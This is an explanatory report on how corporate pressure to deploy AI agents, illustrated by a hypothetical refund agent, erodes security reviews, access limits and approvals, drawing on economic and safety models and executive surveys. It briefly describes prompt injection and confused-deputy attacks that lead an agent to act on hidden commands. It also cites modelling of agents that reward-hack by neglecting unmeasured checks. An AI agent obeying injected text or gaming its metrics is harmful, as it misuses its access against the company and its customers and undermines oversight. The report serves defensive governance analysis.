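# Corporate pressure to deploy AI agents and its effect on safety controls inside companies

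## How a company decides to deploy an AI agent

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that acts in other systems, for example by changing records, running code or sending messages. Companies use agents for work such as sorting support tickets, handling supplier paperwork and installing software updates. Before an agent goes live, usually a manager asks for it, purchasing staff arrange the contract, security staff and lawyers look for ways it could do harm, and an executive signs off. Much of their argument is about controls, which are rules, checks or technical limits meant to prevent or contain harm from a system.

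The people who want an AI agent and the people who check it are accountable for different outcomes. A head of customer service, for example, has to show savings, while the chief information security officer (CISO) has to explain any breach. They can often agree on an agent that does the job within limits, but this is harder when the board wants results within the quarter, as some boards now do.

### Why access rights matter

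An AI agent can act on its own decisions, whereas a chatbot produces text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from cyber security agencies in five countries, describes an agent as an AI model combined with tools, data sources, memory and a way of planning, so that it can pursue a loosely stated goal without a person stepping in. If a chatbot wrongly tells a customer that she qualifies for a refund, a clerk can still refuse it, but an agent with access to the payment system can pay the refund before anyone notices the mistake.

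The same model can therefore be harmless in one job and dangerous in another, depending on which systems it can reach and what it can do there. The agencies say that the privileges a company assigns to an agent directly determine how much risk the agent can introduce. They advise companies never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which makes an agent that pays out money a borderline case.

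Outsiders can also exploit an agent's broad access. A model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, so an agent that processes an email may carry out a command that an attacker has hidden in it. Security staff call this prompt injection. A related weakness is the "confused deputy", in which someone with few rights gets a program with many rights to do what they could not do themselves. For example, any customer can write to a retailer's agent and might get it to use a payment system that the customer cannot access.

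Employees can sometimes give an agent access without an administrator. An OAuth grant lets an outside application act in a user's account without needing the user's password, and the user usually approves it by clicking a button on a consent screen. Unless the company blocks such grants, an employee can connect an agent to a work mailbox in about a minute.

### The request and the purchase

At a hypothetical online retailer, clerks pay refunds by hand. The board has approved a large AI budget and asks the chief executive what the company is getting for it. The chief executive passes the question down and may also set a usage target, which is a goal for how many staff use AI or how much they use it.

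The directors could refuse to let software pay out the company's money without a clerk involved, and nobody inside the company could overrule them. The consultancy Bain, which advises companies on adopting AI, argues that the chief executive and the board should keep revisiting how much risk to take with agents rather than decide once. If they never discuss it, everyone below them has to guess how much risk is acceptable.

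The head of customer service replies with a proposal for an agent that reads each refund request, checks the order against the refund policy and pays the refund. She is now the business sponsor, the manager who wants an agent deployed and answers for its results. She has promised the savings by the end of the quarter, though she can delay or drop the project at any time. Her manager can refuse it, and the chief executive can overrule that manager.

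The retailer will buy the agent from a vendor, so the request goes to purchasing. The purchasing rules in the public handbook of GitLab, a software company, give a fair idea of what happens next. At GitLab, purchasing staff, finance and IT each have a target of two days for their first checks. Legal review then takes 3 to 21 days, and security and privacy reviews take 4 to 14 days each, in parallel. The target period for the security review starts only when the vendor has filled in a questionnaire and sent its documents, which often takes another week or two. A slow vendor can delay the sale, and the sponsor may blame the security team.

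Finance can refuse a request that has no budget, and purchasing can hold the order until it has negotiated the price. A sponsor in a hurry can ask for a faster process. At GitLab, the sponsor would need to show a specific, measurable cost of missing the date, and "Supplier wants it signed today" does not qualify. *Procurement's Power Duo*, an ACC Docket article, advises company lawyers to ask where any deadline comes from, since it is often the end of the vendor's sales quarter.

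### Controls from the security review

The CISO's staff now try to work out what the refund agent could do if something went wrong. Review before launch is itself a control, because someone with authority judges the risk before anyone connects the agent to live systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a formal version in its *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), in which a senior official decides whether the risk of operating a system is acceptable, then approves or denies authorization.

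The reviewers first apply least privilege to the refund agent. This rule limits a user's or program's access to what NIST's definition calls "the minimum necessary to accomplish assigned tasks". The agent can look up the order a customer is writing about and refund the card that paid for it, but it cannot open other customers' orders or enter a new card number.

They also want an allow-list, enforced from outside the agent, that specifies which systems and data the agent may use and which actions it may take. The vendor has offered to write "never refund more than $100 without approval" into the agent's instructions. The reviewers want the payment system to reject any larger refund that a clerk has not approved, whatever the agent sends. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) explains that instructions built into the AI work only when the AI follows them, while a limit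 outside the agent holds even when it misbehaves. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an incomplete or outdated allow-list can leave an agent with more access than anyone intended.

The clerk gives approval through an approval prompt, a request that an agent shows a person before acting. Bain recommends these prompts for any high-stakes or irreversible step. The cyber agencies add that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval.

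The remaining request is for a log, stored where the agent cannot alter it, that records each refund, the data behind it and the account that authorized it. The log helps the company find bad refunds later but does not prevent them. Some fraud will still be hard to spot, because if a fraudster persuades the agent to pay, the log shows an ordinary payment by a trusted program.

The reviewers would also like the agent to spend a month drafting refunds for clerks before it pays any itself. The payment-system limit alone would take six weeks to build, and the quarter ends in three weeks.

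### Legal review and launch

Lawyers can delay the agent while they negotiate the contract, but whether they can block it depends on the risk they find. According to ACC Docket, the legal department usually advises on risk and leaves the decision to the business owner, but it should be able to veto a purchase that might break the law. For example, if the vendor will not pay for mistaken refunds, the head of customer service can accept that risk. If the agent would send customers' data somewhere the law forbids, the lawyers can stop the contract even if she wants to go ahead.

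To launch an agent, an executive approves the spending, IT staff create the agent's accounts, and the sponsor sets the date. The executive can still refuse and IT can still delay, but either would hold up a project that others have already approved. Someone must also be accountable for the agent once it is running, and regulators in some industries expect a named person. Raghu Nandakumara, a vice president at the security company Illumio, told Zorz that the business leader who approved the use should be responsible for the outcome, and the CISO for the limits on the agent and the means of stopping it quickly.

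### Who can overrule the CISO

Suppose the CISO objects to launching without the payment-system limit, and the head of customer service takes the matter to the chief operating officer, who approves the launch anyway. When a more senior person overrules a security objection like this, the decision is called an override. If the chief operating officer puts it in writing, it is also a risk acceptance, a recorded decision to proceed with a known risk, signed by someone with the authority to accept it. Many companies' rules allow this, so a CISO's objection is often only advisory, even when it is called a veto.

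Under GitLab's *Security Third Party Risk Management*, the security team can deny a purchase when a vendor fails its review. The business owner can then accept the documented risk, after which the company's flowchart shows security approving the purchase. To accept the risk, the owner must write a justification and a dated plan for fixing the problem, and get approval from their vice president, from IT and, if security staff think the flaw is severe enough, from a member of the top executive group. The owner must renew the acceptance every year while the problem remains. For exceptions to internal policy, GitLab's *Controlled Document Procedure* allows an appeal, which the chief executive and chief financial officer decide after the legal department writes an opinion.

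Universities also publish such rules, and the CISO's role in them varies. Boston University's *Cyber Risk Management Standard* lets either the head of a unit or the CISO approve acceptance of a low risk, and requires both to approve a moderate one. A high or critical risk needs approval from the chief information officer and either a dean or a vice president, but not the CISO. By contrast, the University System of New Hampshire's *Risk Acceptance Standard* requires the CISO's signature on every acceptance, and the CISO or the chief information officer can revoke it at any time. The unit that accepted the risk also pays for any incident that the CISO traces to it.

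Ruth, Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect is the Enemy of Good*, interviewed 16 current and former chief information security officers (CISOs) in the United States. The CISOs rarely had direct authority over the teams that had to put security measures in place, and relied on persuasion and compromise. "All we can do is highlight [issues]," one said. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited part of it through acquaintances. Because the interviews date from 2023, they describe the position of CISOs in general, not their dealings with agents.

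People disagree about whether this is a defect. A practitioner quoted in Dark Reading's *CISOs Need Backing to Take Charge of Security* points out that a chief financial officer would never let a marketing manager accept a financial risk for the company, and complains that the CISO "takes the fall" when a cyber risk goes wrong. The CISOs whom Ruth and colleagues interviewed mostly saw it differently. They described their work as helping the business take measured risks, and one thought that a perfect security score probably meant overspending. The disagreement is largely about who bears the losses. The refund agent's savings appear in the customer service budget, but a leak of customer data would hurt the whole retailer. New Hampshire's rule reduces this mismatch by charging part of the cost to the unit that signed.

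Leaders can also accept a risk without signing anything. Help Net Security's *Don’t accept risk with a pocket veto* (2018) describes leaders who receive a security recommendation and ignore it until it is too late. The company runs the same risk as it would after a formal acceptance, but has no record of who accepted it or when to review it.

### Four ways a control fails

A control can fail because a senior person overrules it, nobody submits the project for review, the company postpones the control until after launch, or routine approvals and broad access weaken it while it formally stays in place. The refund agent's controls could fail in any of these ways, or in several.

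The chief operating officer's decision overrules a control. It leaves a signed record, and it may be sound if the likely losses are small and the savings large. The danger is that deadlines easily lead to such sign-offs. Boston University gives the owner of a critical risk five days to reduce it if the system holds university data, and tells owners to accept any risk they cannot reduce in time. This rule forces a prompt decision, but it also makes the problems that are hardest to fix the most likely to be formally accepted.

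Now suppose that the head of customer service never sends in a request. One of her team leaders pays for a small refund agent with a company card and connects it to the shared mailbox through an OAuth grant. The team has bypassed all of the company's controls, though they are still in place. This is shadow IT, technology that staff use for work without approval from the IT or security department. When the technology is an AI tool or agent, it is also called shadow AI. Purchasing rules can make this easier. GitLab exempts purchases under $5,000 and spending on corporate cards from its purchase-order policy. Vendors are still subject to security review, but the review normally begins with a purchase request, which a card payment may not produce.

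An agent can also arrive in software the company already owns, for example when the vendor of an approved help-desk program adds a refund feature between contracts. GitLab asks employees to tell the security team about such new AI features, which works only if someone notices the feature and reports it. Ruth and colleagues found that other teams reported changes inconsistently because reporting didn't help them meet their own goals.

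A limit on an agent's access is harder to add after launch than before it. The retailer launches on time, gives the agent access to every order and payment, and promises to narrow that access next quarter. Some checks do belong after launch. At GitLab, business owners confirm at that stage that access, logging and connections to other systems are in order. GitLab generally refuses to approve first and assess later, but it allows an exception for critical needs. The business owner and their vice president are then notified and warned that missing documents may be escalated to the top executives. The retailer's promise, by contrast, has no owner and no date. By next quarter the agent is paying most refunds, the clerks have moved to other work, and any new limit might break something that customers rely on. Organizations plan to lock agents down once they understand them better, Nandakumara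 told Zorz, "but that day rarely comes". He works for a company that sells security products and gives no figures, but the refund example shows why he could be right.

Failure is hardest to see when a control wears down gradually. Suppose the retailer did everything the reviewers wanted, and a clerk now gets 400 refund approval prompts a day. Nearly all the refunds are fine, so after a few weeks she approves them without opening the order, and the log still shows 400 human approvals. Bain argues more generally that no supervisor can review thousands of actions a day.

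Limits on access weaken too, as the company adds permissions that each make sense. The retailer's refund agent gets permission to change addresses because parcels keep coming back, then to issue store credit, then to edit loyalty accounts, and nobody removes any of these permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call this scope creep. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent wide access "to reduce friction" and checks its permissions only once, at the start. An attacker who breaks into a minor connected tool then gains the right to change contracts and approve payments. After the additions at the retailer, an auditor with a checklist would still find a launch review, an allow-list, approval prompts and a log.

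## Models of how pressure for returns weakens controls

The retailer's refund agent could lose its controls through a series of decisions that each made sense to the person making it. Economists, engineers and sociologists have models of how that happens, which differ on whether people are responding to a bonus, a long wait, tiredness with rules, or a run of good luck. The models were developed with teachers, office workers, ferries and space shuttles in mind, so applying them to AI agents takes some guesswork. The worked examples below use invented numbers, so the direction of each result matters more than its size.

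### Rewarding one task out of two

As sponsor of the refund agent, the head of customer service has to get it running and make sure it is safe. The company can count the refunds the agent pays, but it can hardly count the mistakes she prevents. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models how rewarding work that is easy to measure affects work that is not. Its main example is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics of such schemes expect teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and writing, which the test doesn't measure.

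In a simplified version of their model, the manager puts effort *d* into deployment and effort *c* into care, such as narrowing the agent's access. The company pays her *b* for each unit of deployment. Each unit of care is worth *m* to her without any bonus, perhaps because she takes pride in her work or fears the blame for a leak. Effort gets more tiring the more of it she puts in, and γ (gamma) measures how much work on one task adds to the cost of working on the other. She chooses *d* and *c* to maximise

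bd + mc − ½(d² + c²) − γdc

At her best choice, a little more of either task would bring her exactly what it costs. That gives b = d + γc for deployment and m = c + γd for care, and solving the two together gives

c = (m − γb) / (1 − γ²)

When γ is positive, the tasks are substitutes, which *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) defines as tasks where effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other. Two tasks that compete for the same working hours are an example. With *m* and γ both at 0.5, as the company raises the deployment reward from 0.4 to 0.8 to 1.0, care falls from 0.40 to 0.13 to 0, while deployment effort rises from 0.20 to 0.73 to 1.00. The manager values care as much as before, since *m* has not changed, but time spent on care takes time away from deployment, which now earns a larger reward.

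If *b* rises to 1.0, the company would have to raise *m* from 0.5 to 0.8 to keep care at 0.40. The University System of New Hampshire has a rule that charges a unit for incidents that follow from a risk the unit accepted, which would tend to raise *m*.

The company could also pay employees less for deployment. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage with no bonus can be the best contract, even if the worker does not mind risk and the company can measure part of the work. In their example of a home renovation, the owner can check whether the builder finishes on time but cannot measure attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, and both tasks draw on the same hours, any bonus for punctuality leaves the owner worse off. They also point to fast-food chains, where managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit bonus on sales or profits, while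 franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales. That fits the theory, though fast food is very different from software security.

The model assumes that a company understands the trade-off and sets *b* accordingly. Explaining why a board would set the reward too high therefore requires a further assumption, either that the directors underestimate the need for care or that somebody else will bear the losses.

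Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that restrictions can replace rewards. A retailer that cannot measure how careful its staff are can still have IT refuse to create an agent's accounts until the security review is done. It can also divide the work, giving easily measured tasks to one person with a strong bonus and hard-to-measure tasks to another with a weak one, much as companies do with sales and security teams. They admit that their model exaggerates how freely a company can divide work. A security team can write an allow-list, for instance, but it needs the sponsor's staff to explain what the refund agent needs to access.

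Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds in its usual form that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target. The multitask model predicts that employees will neglect care even if every deployment the company pays for is useful. Goodhart's law adds that the deployments may not be useful either. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher caught in 1989 giving her students the answers to a statewide test, which could raise their scores without teaching them anything. Similarly, if a leaderboard ranks employees by AI tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, they can raise their rank by running pointless jobs. The company's directors then lack a clear view of both the returns on AI and its risks.

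AI agents, like their sponsors, may neglect work that isn't measured. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the multitask result to the agent itself, modelling it as the party that shifts effort towards whatever its designers measure. If the vendor trained the refund agent to close tickets quickly, and the retailer pays the agent's sponsor for closed tickets, the agent and the sponsor both have an incentive to neglect the same checks.

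### Waiting for review

When a separate security team reviews proposals, the sponsor's bonus doesn't affect how careful the review is, but sponsors have to wait for it. Suppose the reviewers can clear 10 proposals a week and teams submit λ (lambda) a week. In the simplest standard queue, the mean wait, including the review itself, is 1/(10 − λ) weeks. That is one working day at five submissions a week, one week at nine, and two weeks at nine and a half, so going from nine to nine and a half adds more delay than going from zero to nine.

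Each week of delay costs a team $2,000 in lost savings. A team that skips the review has a 5% chance of a $50,000 penalty, an expected cost of $2,500, so skipping is cheaper once the wait passes 1.25 weeks. If teams produce 12 proposals a week, the reviewers cannot keep up, and enough teams skip the review to bring the wait down to 1.25 weeks. At that point, teams submit 9.2 proposals a week for review and launch the other 2.8 without it.

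| Case | Submitted per week | Not submitted | Mean wait in weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 9.2 | 2.8 | 1.25 |
| Penalty doubles to $100,000 | 9.6 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Delay costs $4,000 a week | 8.4 | 3.6 | 0.63 |
| Teams have 15 proposals a week | 9.2 | 5.8 | 1.25 |
| Reviewers can clear 13 a week | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| Reviewers can clear 20 a week | 12 | 0 | 0.13 |

Doubling the penalty achieves little because teams submit twelve proposals a week and reviewers can handle only ten. At least two proposals a week will go without a review however harsh the penalty is, unless their teams abandon them. Doubling review capacity stops teams from skipping reviews, but raising it to about 13 a week would be enough.

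A CISO who relies on the review team's own figures could easily miss that more agents are bypassing review. If the board wants results sooner and the cost of delay doubles, more teams skip the review, and the shorter queue makes the security team look faster. If the number of proposals grows from 12 to 15, all three additional ones bypass the review, while the reviewers' workload and waiting times stay the same. Counting the agents that are actually running would reveal the problem.

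The formula assumes that proposals arrive at random and that review times vary a lot. A steadier flow would shorten the queue and change the 9.2 figure, but the reviewers would still be short of capacity.

The assumption that a team can skip at all matters much more. If IT blocks every agent that lacks an approval, the queue grows until sponsors drop projects or ask an executive for an override, and the pressure moves from the team leader with a company card to the chief operating officer. The assumption that all teams face the same costs is also important. In a real company, the teams with the most urgent projects would skip first, and those projects may well touch payments or customer data. Long waits do occur, as at FinCo, a company in the case studies further on, but only evidence can show what share of teams would rather skip than wait.

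Reviewers could also exempt low-risk proposals from full review. If they exempt four of the twelve, the other eight wait half a week and no team has a reason to skip review. Four proposals then go without a full review, up from 2.8, but the security team chooses them for their low risk instead of leaving the most impatient teams to exempt themselves.

### The compliance budget

*The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) argues that companies should treat employees' willingness to do security tasks, such as logging in to several systems, changing passwords and attending training, like a financial budget, which can run out. The paper draws on interviews with 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. The main factors were the drawbacks and benefits that employees saw for themselves and for the company. According to the summary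 of the theory in *Confident yet Concerned* (2026), employees may refuse to comply or find ways around the rules when the budget runs out.

In *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, Sasse stresses that the burden adds up across tasks, and that the effort employees perceive matters more than what a manager could measure. One of her examples is a worker who spends 30 minutes a day logging in. Suppose the refund clerk also spends 30 minutes logging in and will tolerate 40 minutes of security work a day. She has ten minutes left for her 400 approval prompts, or 1.5 seconds each. If the company cut her login time to ten minutes, she would have three times as long for each refund, without any change to the refund agent.

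In the compliance budget model, a new rule in one place can weaken a control somewhere else, and the CISO who added the rule may never connect the two. None of the other models predicts this. In the queue example, teams compare only the burden of one review with the penalty for skipping it, so the company's password rules don't affect their decision.

Pressure for returns weakens controls because security work competes with paid work for employees' time. Bentham's Gaze, a blog by researchers at University College London, points out that busy employees often have to find the time for security themselves. The review *Cyber Security Behaviour In Organisations* (2020) describes employees who knowingly break a policy because they see it as a waste of time. It also reports survey evidence that people comply less when they think their employer is lax about security. An executive who lets one AI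 agent skip review might therefore reduce compliance with unrelated rules.

The theory's weakness is that researchers can't directly observe the size of a person's budget, and if they infer it from the moment she stops complying, the theory can explain anything she does. To test it, they would have to add or remove one burden and see whether compliance with a different rule changes. The seventeen interviews are enough to suggest such a test, but not to show how it would turn out.

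### Drift towards the limit of safe operation

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish safety researcher Rasmussen (1997) modelled what happens when many people adapt at once. He described all the ways of doing a job as an area with three edges. Past one edge the company goes broke, past another the staff have more work than they can bear, and past the third accidents happen. Managers move work away from the first edge by cutting costs, and staff move away from the second by looking for easier methods. Together, these changes push the work towards the third. Small everyday variations keep it moving, so eventually somebody crosses that edge.

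Rasmussen's leading example is the Zeebrugge disaster of 1987, in which the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off the Belgian coast. He traced it to decisions that separate departments and organisations made about the ship's equipment, cargo, passengers, timetable and docking. The people making these decisions were each trying to keep costs down in their own area, and none could see how their decisions would combine.

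He thought that several layers of defence made this harder to notice, because a gap in one layer has no visible effect while the others hold. Suppose a retailer receives two fraudulent refund requests a week and has three independent checks that each stop 90% of them. On average, one request gets through every 500 weeks. If clerks stop reading the prompts carefully and their check stops only half, one gets through every 100 weeks, and the clerks will probably see nothing wrong for more than a year. If the payments team, reassured by the clerks, then relaxes its limit to the same degree, and the team that maintains the allow-list does too, a fraudulent request gets through about every four weeks.

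Rasmussen's account goes beyond the multitask model by explaining how a manager with a moderate bonus might do nothing reckless and still contribute to an accident. How much care she needs to take depends on shortcuts she doesn't know about. Rasmussen also argued that if a particular trigger had been absent, another would probably have set off the same accident later, so it would be a mistake to look for one bad decision afterwards.

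He was sceptical of wider safety margins, which people tend to use up by working closer to the edge, and of safety campaigns, which work only while someone keeps them going against the daily pressure. He preferred to make the edge visible and let staff practise near it. At the retailer, the security team could send fake fraudulent requests every month and tell each team which ones its check had missed.

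A later simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduced the drift Rasmussen described. Because the simulation was built on his assumptions, it shows that they are enough to produce drift, but it cannot be used to estimate how often real companies drift.

### Normalization of deviance

In Rasmussen's account, people could stay out of danger if they saw the edge. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA, which had warning signs for years and still lost two space shuttles. It lost *Challenger* in 1986, when rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of the boosters, and *Columbia* in 2003, after a piece of insulating foam had damaged a wing at launch. Engineers had seen damaged O-rings and falling foam on earlier flights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) put foam loss from one location on the fuel tank at 10% of the flights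 with visible evidence.

*System Effects* explains how these defects came to seem acceptable. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with less or none, which persuaded engineers that their repair had worked. Others were weak, because they arose in circumstances so unusual that nobody expected a repeat. The rest became routine, and people took the recurring damage as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. Every safe return supported the decision to fly again. Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance.

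The sociologist Diane Vaughan had expected to find misconduct. The official inquiry made it look as if there had been "amoral, calculating managers", she told Columbia Magazine in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, but the records showed that NASA had a clear decision process and consistently followed it. The night before the *Challenger* launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, did advise against launching below 53°F, and their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. It was 36°F at liftoff. But by then, years of successful flights had made O-ring damage look tolerable, and the engineers lacked the data to prove that this launch was different.

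NASA's Flight Readiness Review was open and deliberately adversarial, but it did not stop the gradual acceptance of damage, because its senior members depended on the project teams for their information. Each time a team judged the damage safe, its conclusion became the starting point for the next review. Vaughan calls the underlying problem structural secrecy. Everyone had heard of the defects, but the way the organisation passed information along hid how serious they were.

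GitLab's annual renewal of risk acceptances could fail in the same way. Suppose the retailer adopts that rule, and its refund agent sends a few payments to the wrong person every week. After a year, the sponsor can point to 52 weeks without a serious loss and sign again. Her record is honest and complete, and she may believe the agent is safe. A stiffer penalty would not change her mind, because she does not think she is breaking a rule or taking a dangerous shortcut. Vaughan's account differs in this respect from the multitask and queue models, in which people know what they are skipping.

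Under this model, companies are also more likely to normalize ambiguous risks than obvious ones. NASA grounded the shuttle for defects that clearly threatened it, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine, but kept flying with defects whose danger was ambiguous. Similarly, a retailer would probably switch off an agent that emptied the company's bank account, but would be more likely to come to accept one that occasionally reads an order it shouldn't.

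Vaughan's evidence comes from two disasters at one government agency, and inquiries rarely examine organisations that tolerated a defect for decades without harm. She acknowledges part of this problem, noting that looking back after *Columbia* draws attention to what went wrong, while the accidents that NASA's reforms prevented go unrecorded.

### When pressure pays for controls

Pressure for returns may also produce the money and motivation for better controls. The multitask formula allows for this when γ is negative, meaning the tasks are complements and work on one makes the other easier. With γ at −0.5 and everything else as before, care rises from 0.93 to 1.20 to 1.33 as the deployment reward increases.

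Whether γ is positive or negative probably depends on the control. A test system with fake orders helps developers launch the refund agent sooner and also catches bad refunds, so a sponsor in a hurry has reason to build one. An approval prompt for every refund only slows her down. Pressure is therefore likely to improve testing and weaken human approval at the same company. A study that combines the two could find no effect.

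Returns can pay for reviewers too. In the queue example, nobody skips review as long as the reviewers can clear 0.8 more proposals a week than teams submit. A company that doubles its proposals to 24 a week would need capacity for 24.8, a proportionally smaller margin than before. But the funding has to arrive in time and continue. According to Vaughan, NASA's funding and safety staff grew after *Challenger*, but budget cuts then reversed the gains. A series of safe flights made it look reasonable to spend less on safety.

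Delay also costs money. In the starting case, the 9.2 teams that submit each week lose $2,500 each while they wait, or $23,000 altogether. Doubling the review capacity would reduce the loss to $3,000. If the additional reviewers cost less than $20,000 a week, they would save the company money even if they prevented no incidents. A CISO might find it easier to persuade a board with this argument than with a warning about breaches.

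The best level of control is also lower than the highest possible one. For the manager with γ at 0.5, if a unit of deployment and a unit of care are each worth 1 to the company, the best reward for deployment is 0.5. She then supplies 0.33 of care, and the total, which is what she and the company gain minus her effort, is 0.67. If the company paid nothing for deployment, she would supply more care, 0.50, but deploy nothing, and the total would be 0.63. Paying the full value of 1.0 leads to no care and the lowest of the three totals, 0.50.

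Others have reached similar conclusions without using algebra. *Costs and benefits of authentication advice* (2020) cites security researcher Cormac Herley's argument that users who reject security advice are economically rational. Rasmussen thought working close to a known limit might be safer than demanding a huge margin that erodes unpredictably under pressure.

Skipping a review is sometimes better for the company. Suppose one proposed agent has a 1% chance of causing a $20,000 loss, an expected cost of $200. Making it wait 1.25 weeks for review costs $2,500, so the company is better off skipping the review if it has no other benefit. Another agent has a 1% chance of causing a $5 million loss, an expected cost of $50,000. Skipping its review leaves the company worse off even if the review would catch only a tenth of the risk. Both teams face the same expected penalty of $2,500 for skipping,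 so both skip once the wait exceeds 1.25 weeks. A penalty that rose with the possible loss could deter the second team without deterring the first, but someone would first have to estimate that loss, and the sponsor has an incentive to underestimate it.

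## What surveys of executives, security teams and employees report

In the models, controls weaken when a board raises the reward for deployment or the penalty for waiting. Surveys can show whether people inside companies feel that pressure and what they think has happened to their controls. In 2026, pollsters asked thousands of executives, security staff and employees about both. Companies that sell AI software, consulting or security products provided most of the funding, and results on the same subject can differ by thirty points depending on the wording.

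### Chief executives and boards

Dataiku sells software for building and governing AI. Its press release *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job* (2026) reports on an online survey that the Harris Poll ran in February 2026 among 900 chief executives in eight countries, all at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Of these, 80% said their job would be at risk by the end of the year if AI failed, up from 74% a year earlier. Two of the release's figures are inconsistent. The headline has 78% where the text has 80%, and the share of chief executives whose boards press them for measurable results is 62% in one paragraph and 67% in another.

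The Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises companies on AI, got a lower figure from a similar question. For its AI Radar survey, BCG (2026) polled 2,360 executives in 16 markets, including 640 chief executives. Half of the chief executives said yes when asked whether their "job stability depends on getting AI investments and strategy right by 2026". The wording probably explains some of the gap, since chief executives can admit that they might lose their job over a failed AI programme without thinking that the job depends on AI. BCG also included smaller companies, with revenue from $100 million.

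BCG's press release says half of chief executives believe their jobs are on the line "if AI does not pay off", although the question did not mention returns. Deploying an agent that leaked customer data would also count as getting AI strategy wrong, so some of these executives may be worried about the same thing as their CISOs.

BCG asked chief executives to pick the statement that best described how they felt about investing in AI. In every region, more said they were confident that AI would pay off than said they felt pressured to act or risk falling behind. The share who were confident ranged from 44% in the United Kingdom to 76% in India. The share who felt pressured was 26% in the United Kingdom, 23% in the United States, 8% in Greater China and 3% in India. Executives who felt both could pick only one statement, so these figures understate how common pressure is. They do suggest that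 many leaders who push for agents believe in them. A CISO who objects to a deployment at such a company has to contend with that belief as well as the deadline.

Most companies don't seem ready to cut AI funding, either. Only 6% of BCG's respondents said their organisation would pull back if its AI investments failed to produce the desired financial effect within 12 months. That fits poorly with Dataiku's description of boards as running out of patience, though a board can keep funding AI and still replace the person in charge of it.

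Dataiku found that the share of chief executives confident about deploying agents at scale fell from 41% to 31% in a year, yet 83% planned to deploy them in full production in 2026. So at least 52% planned to deploy agents without that confidence. Some of them may still have been fairly sure of success, if the survey counted only the top answer as confident. But just over half of the chief executives had delayed AI projects because of uncertainty about regulation, up from 37%, and they ranked governance above staff skills as a condition for success.

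BCG's *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026) has evidence on where the pressure might start. In March 2026, BCG surveyed 351 chief executives and 274 board members at companies with at least $100 million in revenue, about three-quarters of which were private. Approximately 60% of the chief executives agreed that "My board is rushing AI transformation" (the two figures for agreement in BCG's chart, 54% and 7%, add up to 61%). This is the chief executives' opinion of their boards, and they have an interest in blaming the board for a pace they may have set themselves.

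BCG adds that directors who are less sure of their AI knowledge are more likely to think their company is moving too slowly, and suggests that knowing less makes them feel more urgency. The evidence is very thin because BCG's chart covers directors who called themselves uncertain about AI, and only 2% of the 274 directors did, or about five people.

Across BCG's full sample, chief executives thought that 35% of their performance evaluation depended on hitting targets for the return on AI, while directors put it at 27%. In the multitask model, a manager responds to the reward she believes she will get, so a chief executive who overestimates it will push harder than the board intended. If the gap holds within individual companies, which BCG did not test, a board could reduce the pressure by telling the chief executive how much AI counts in the evaluation. One director who answered BCG's request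 for comments seemed aware of the danger and asked chief executives not to "apply pressure that incentivizes your team to make rash decisions".

### Pressure on the people who approve AI

TrendAI, the AI security business of the software company Trend Micro, asked the most direct question about approvals. Its *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026) reports that, in a survey Sapio Research ran in 23 countries, 67% of 3,700 business and IT decision-makers had "felt pressured to approve AI despite security concerns". The respondents were people with a say in the decision, so the 67% could include a head of customer service who felt hurried by her boss as well as a CISO. It would also include anyone who felt pressure once and refused.

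TrendAI also reports that one in seven described the concerns as "extreme" but overridden, to keep up with competitors and demand inside the company. This is the closest any of the surveys comes to a rate of overrides, but it is unclear whether the figure is a share of all 3,700 respondents (about 530 people) or only of those who felt pressure (about 350 people, or fewer than one in ten of the whole sample).

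It is also unclear who overrode the concerns. The American press release describes them as "overridden", which suggests that someone senior dismissed them. The international edition describes respondents as "overriding them", which suggests that people went ahead against their own judgement. Only a dismissal by someone senior would count as an override. A sponsor who sets aside her own doubts leaves no objection for anyone to record. The two editions also give different figures, 64% and 55%, for the share of respondents with only moderate confidence in their understanding of AI law.

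In Australia, TrendAI found that 19% of respondents called the concerns extreme but overridden, compared with one in seven worldwide. Yet 64% of Australian organisations had comprehensive AI policies, against 38% worldwide. Based on this comparison between countries, written policies do not seem to stop people from overriding concerns. They may even make overriding easier to notice, because a policy gives staff somewhere to raise an objection before somebody dismisses it.

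In a later survey, reported by Zorz in October 2026, 62% of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, identifies the sponsor as Illumio, which sells software that restricts what systems can connect to. This is the best available sign that companies often postpone controls until after launch. However, the answer could refer to anything from a missing allow-list on a payment agent to a training course that started a week late, and respondents did not have to say why the safeguards came late.

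About 70% of Illumio's respondents also said their companies let AI make decisions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, and 56% said they were willing to accept more cyber risk than 12 months before. Neither answer shows that a control failed. AI models improved a great deal over that year, and a company that has watched an agent draft refunds correctly for months may have good reason to let it pay small ones. But Vaughan's shuttle engineers had also seen a run of good results, and a respondent who accepts a risk out of habit would probably give the same answer as one who has measured it.

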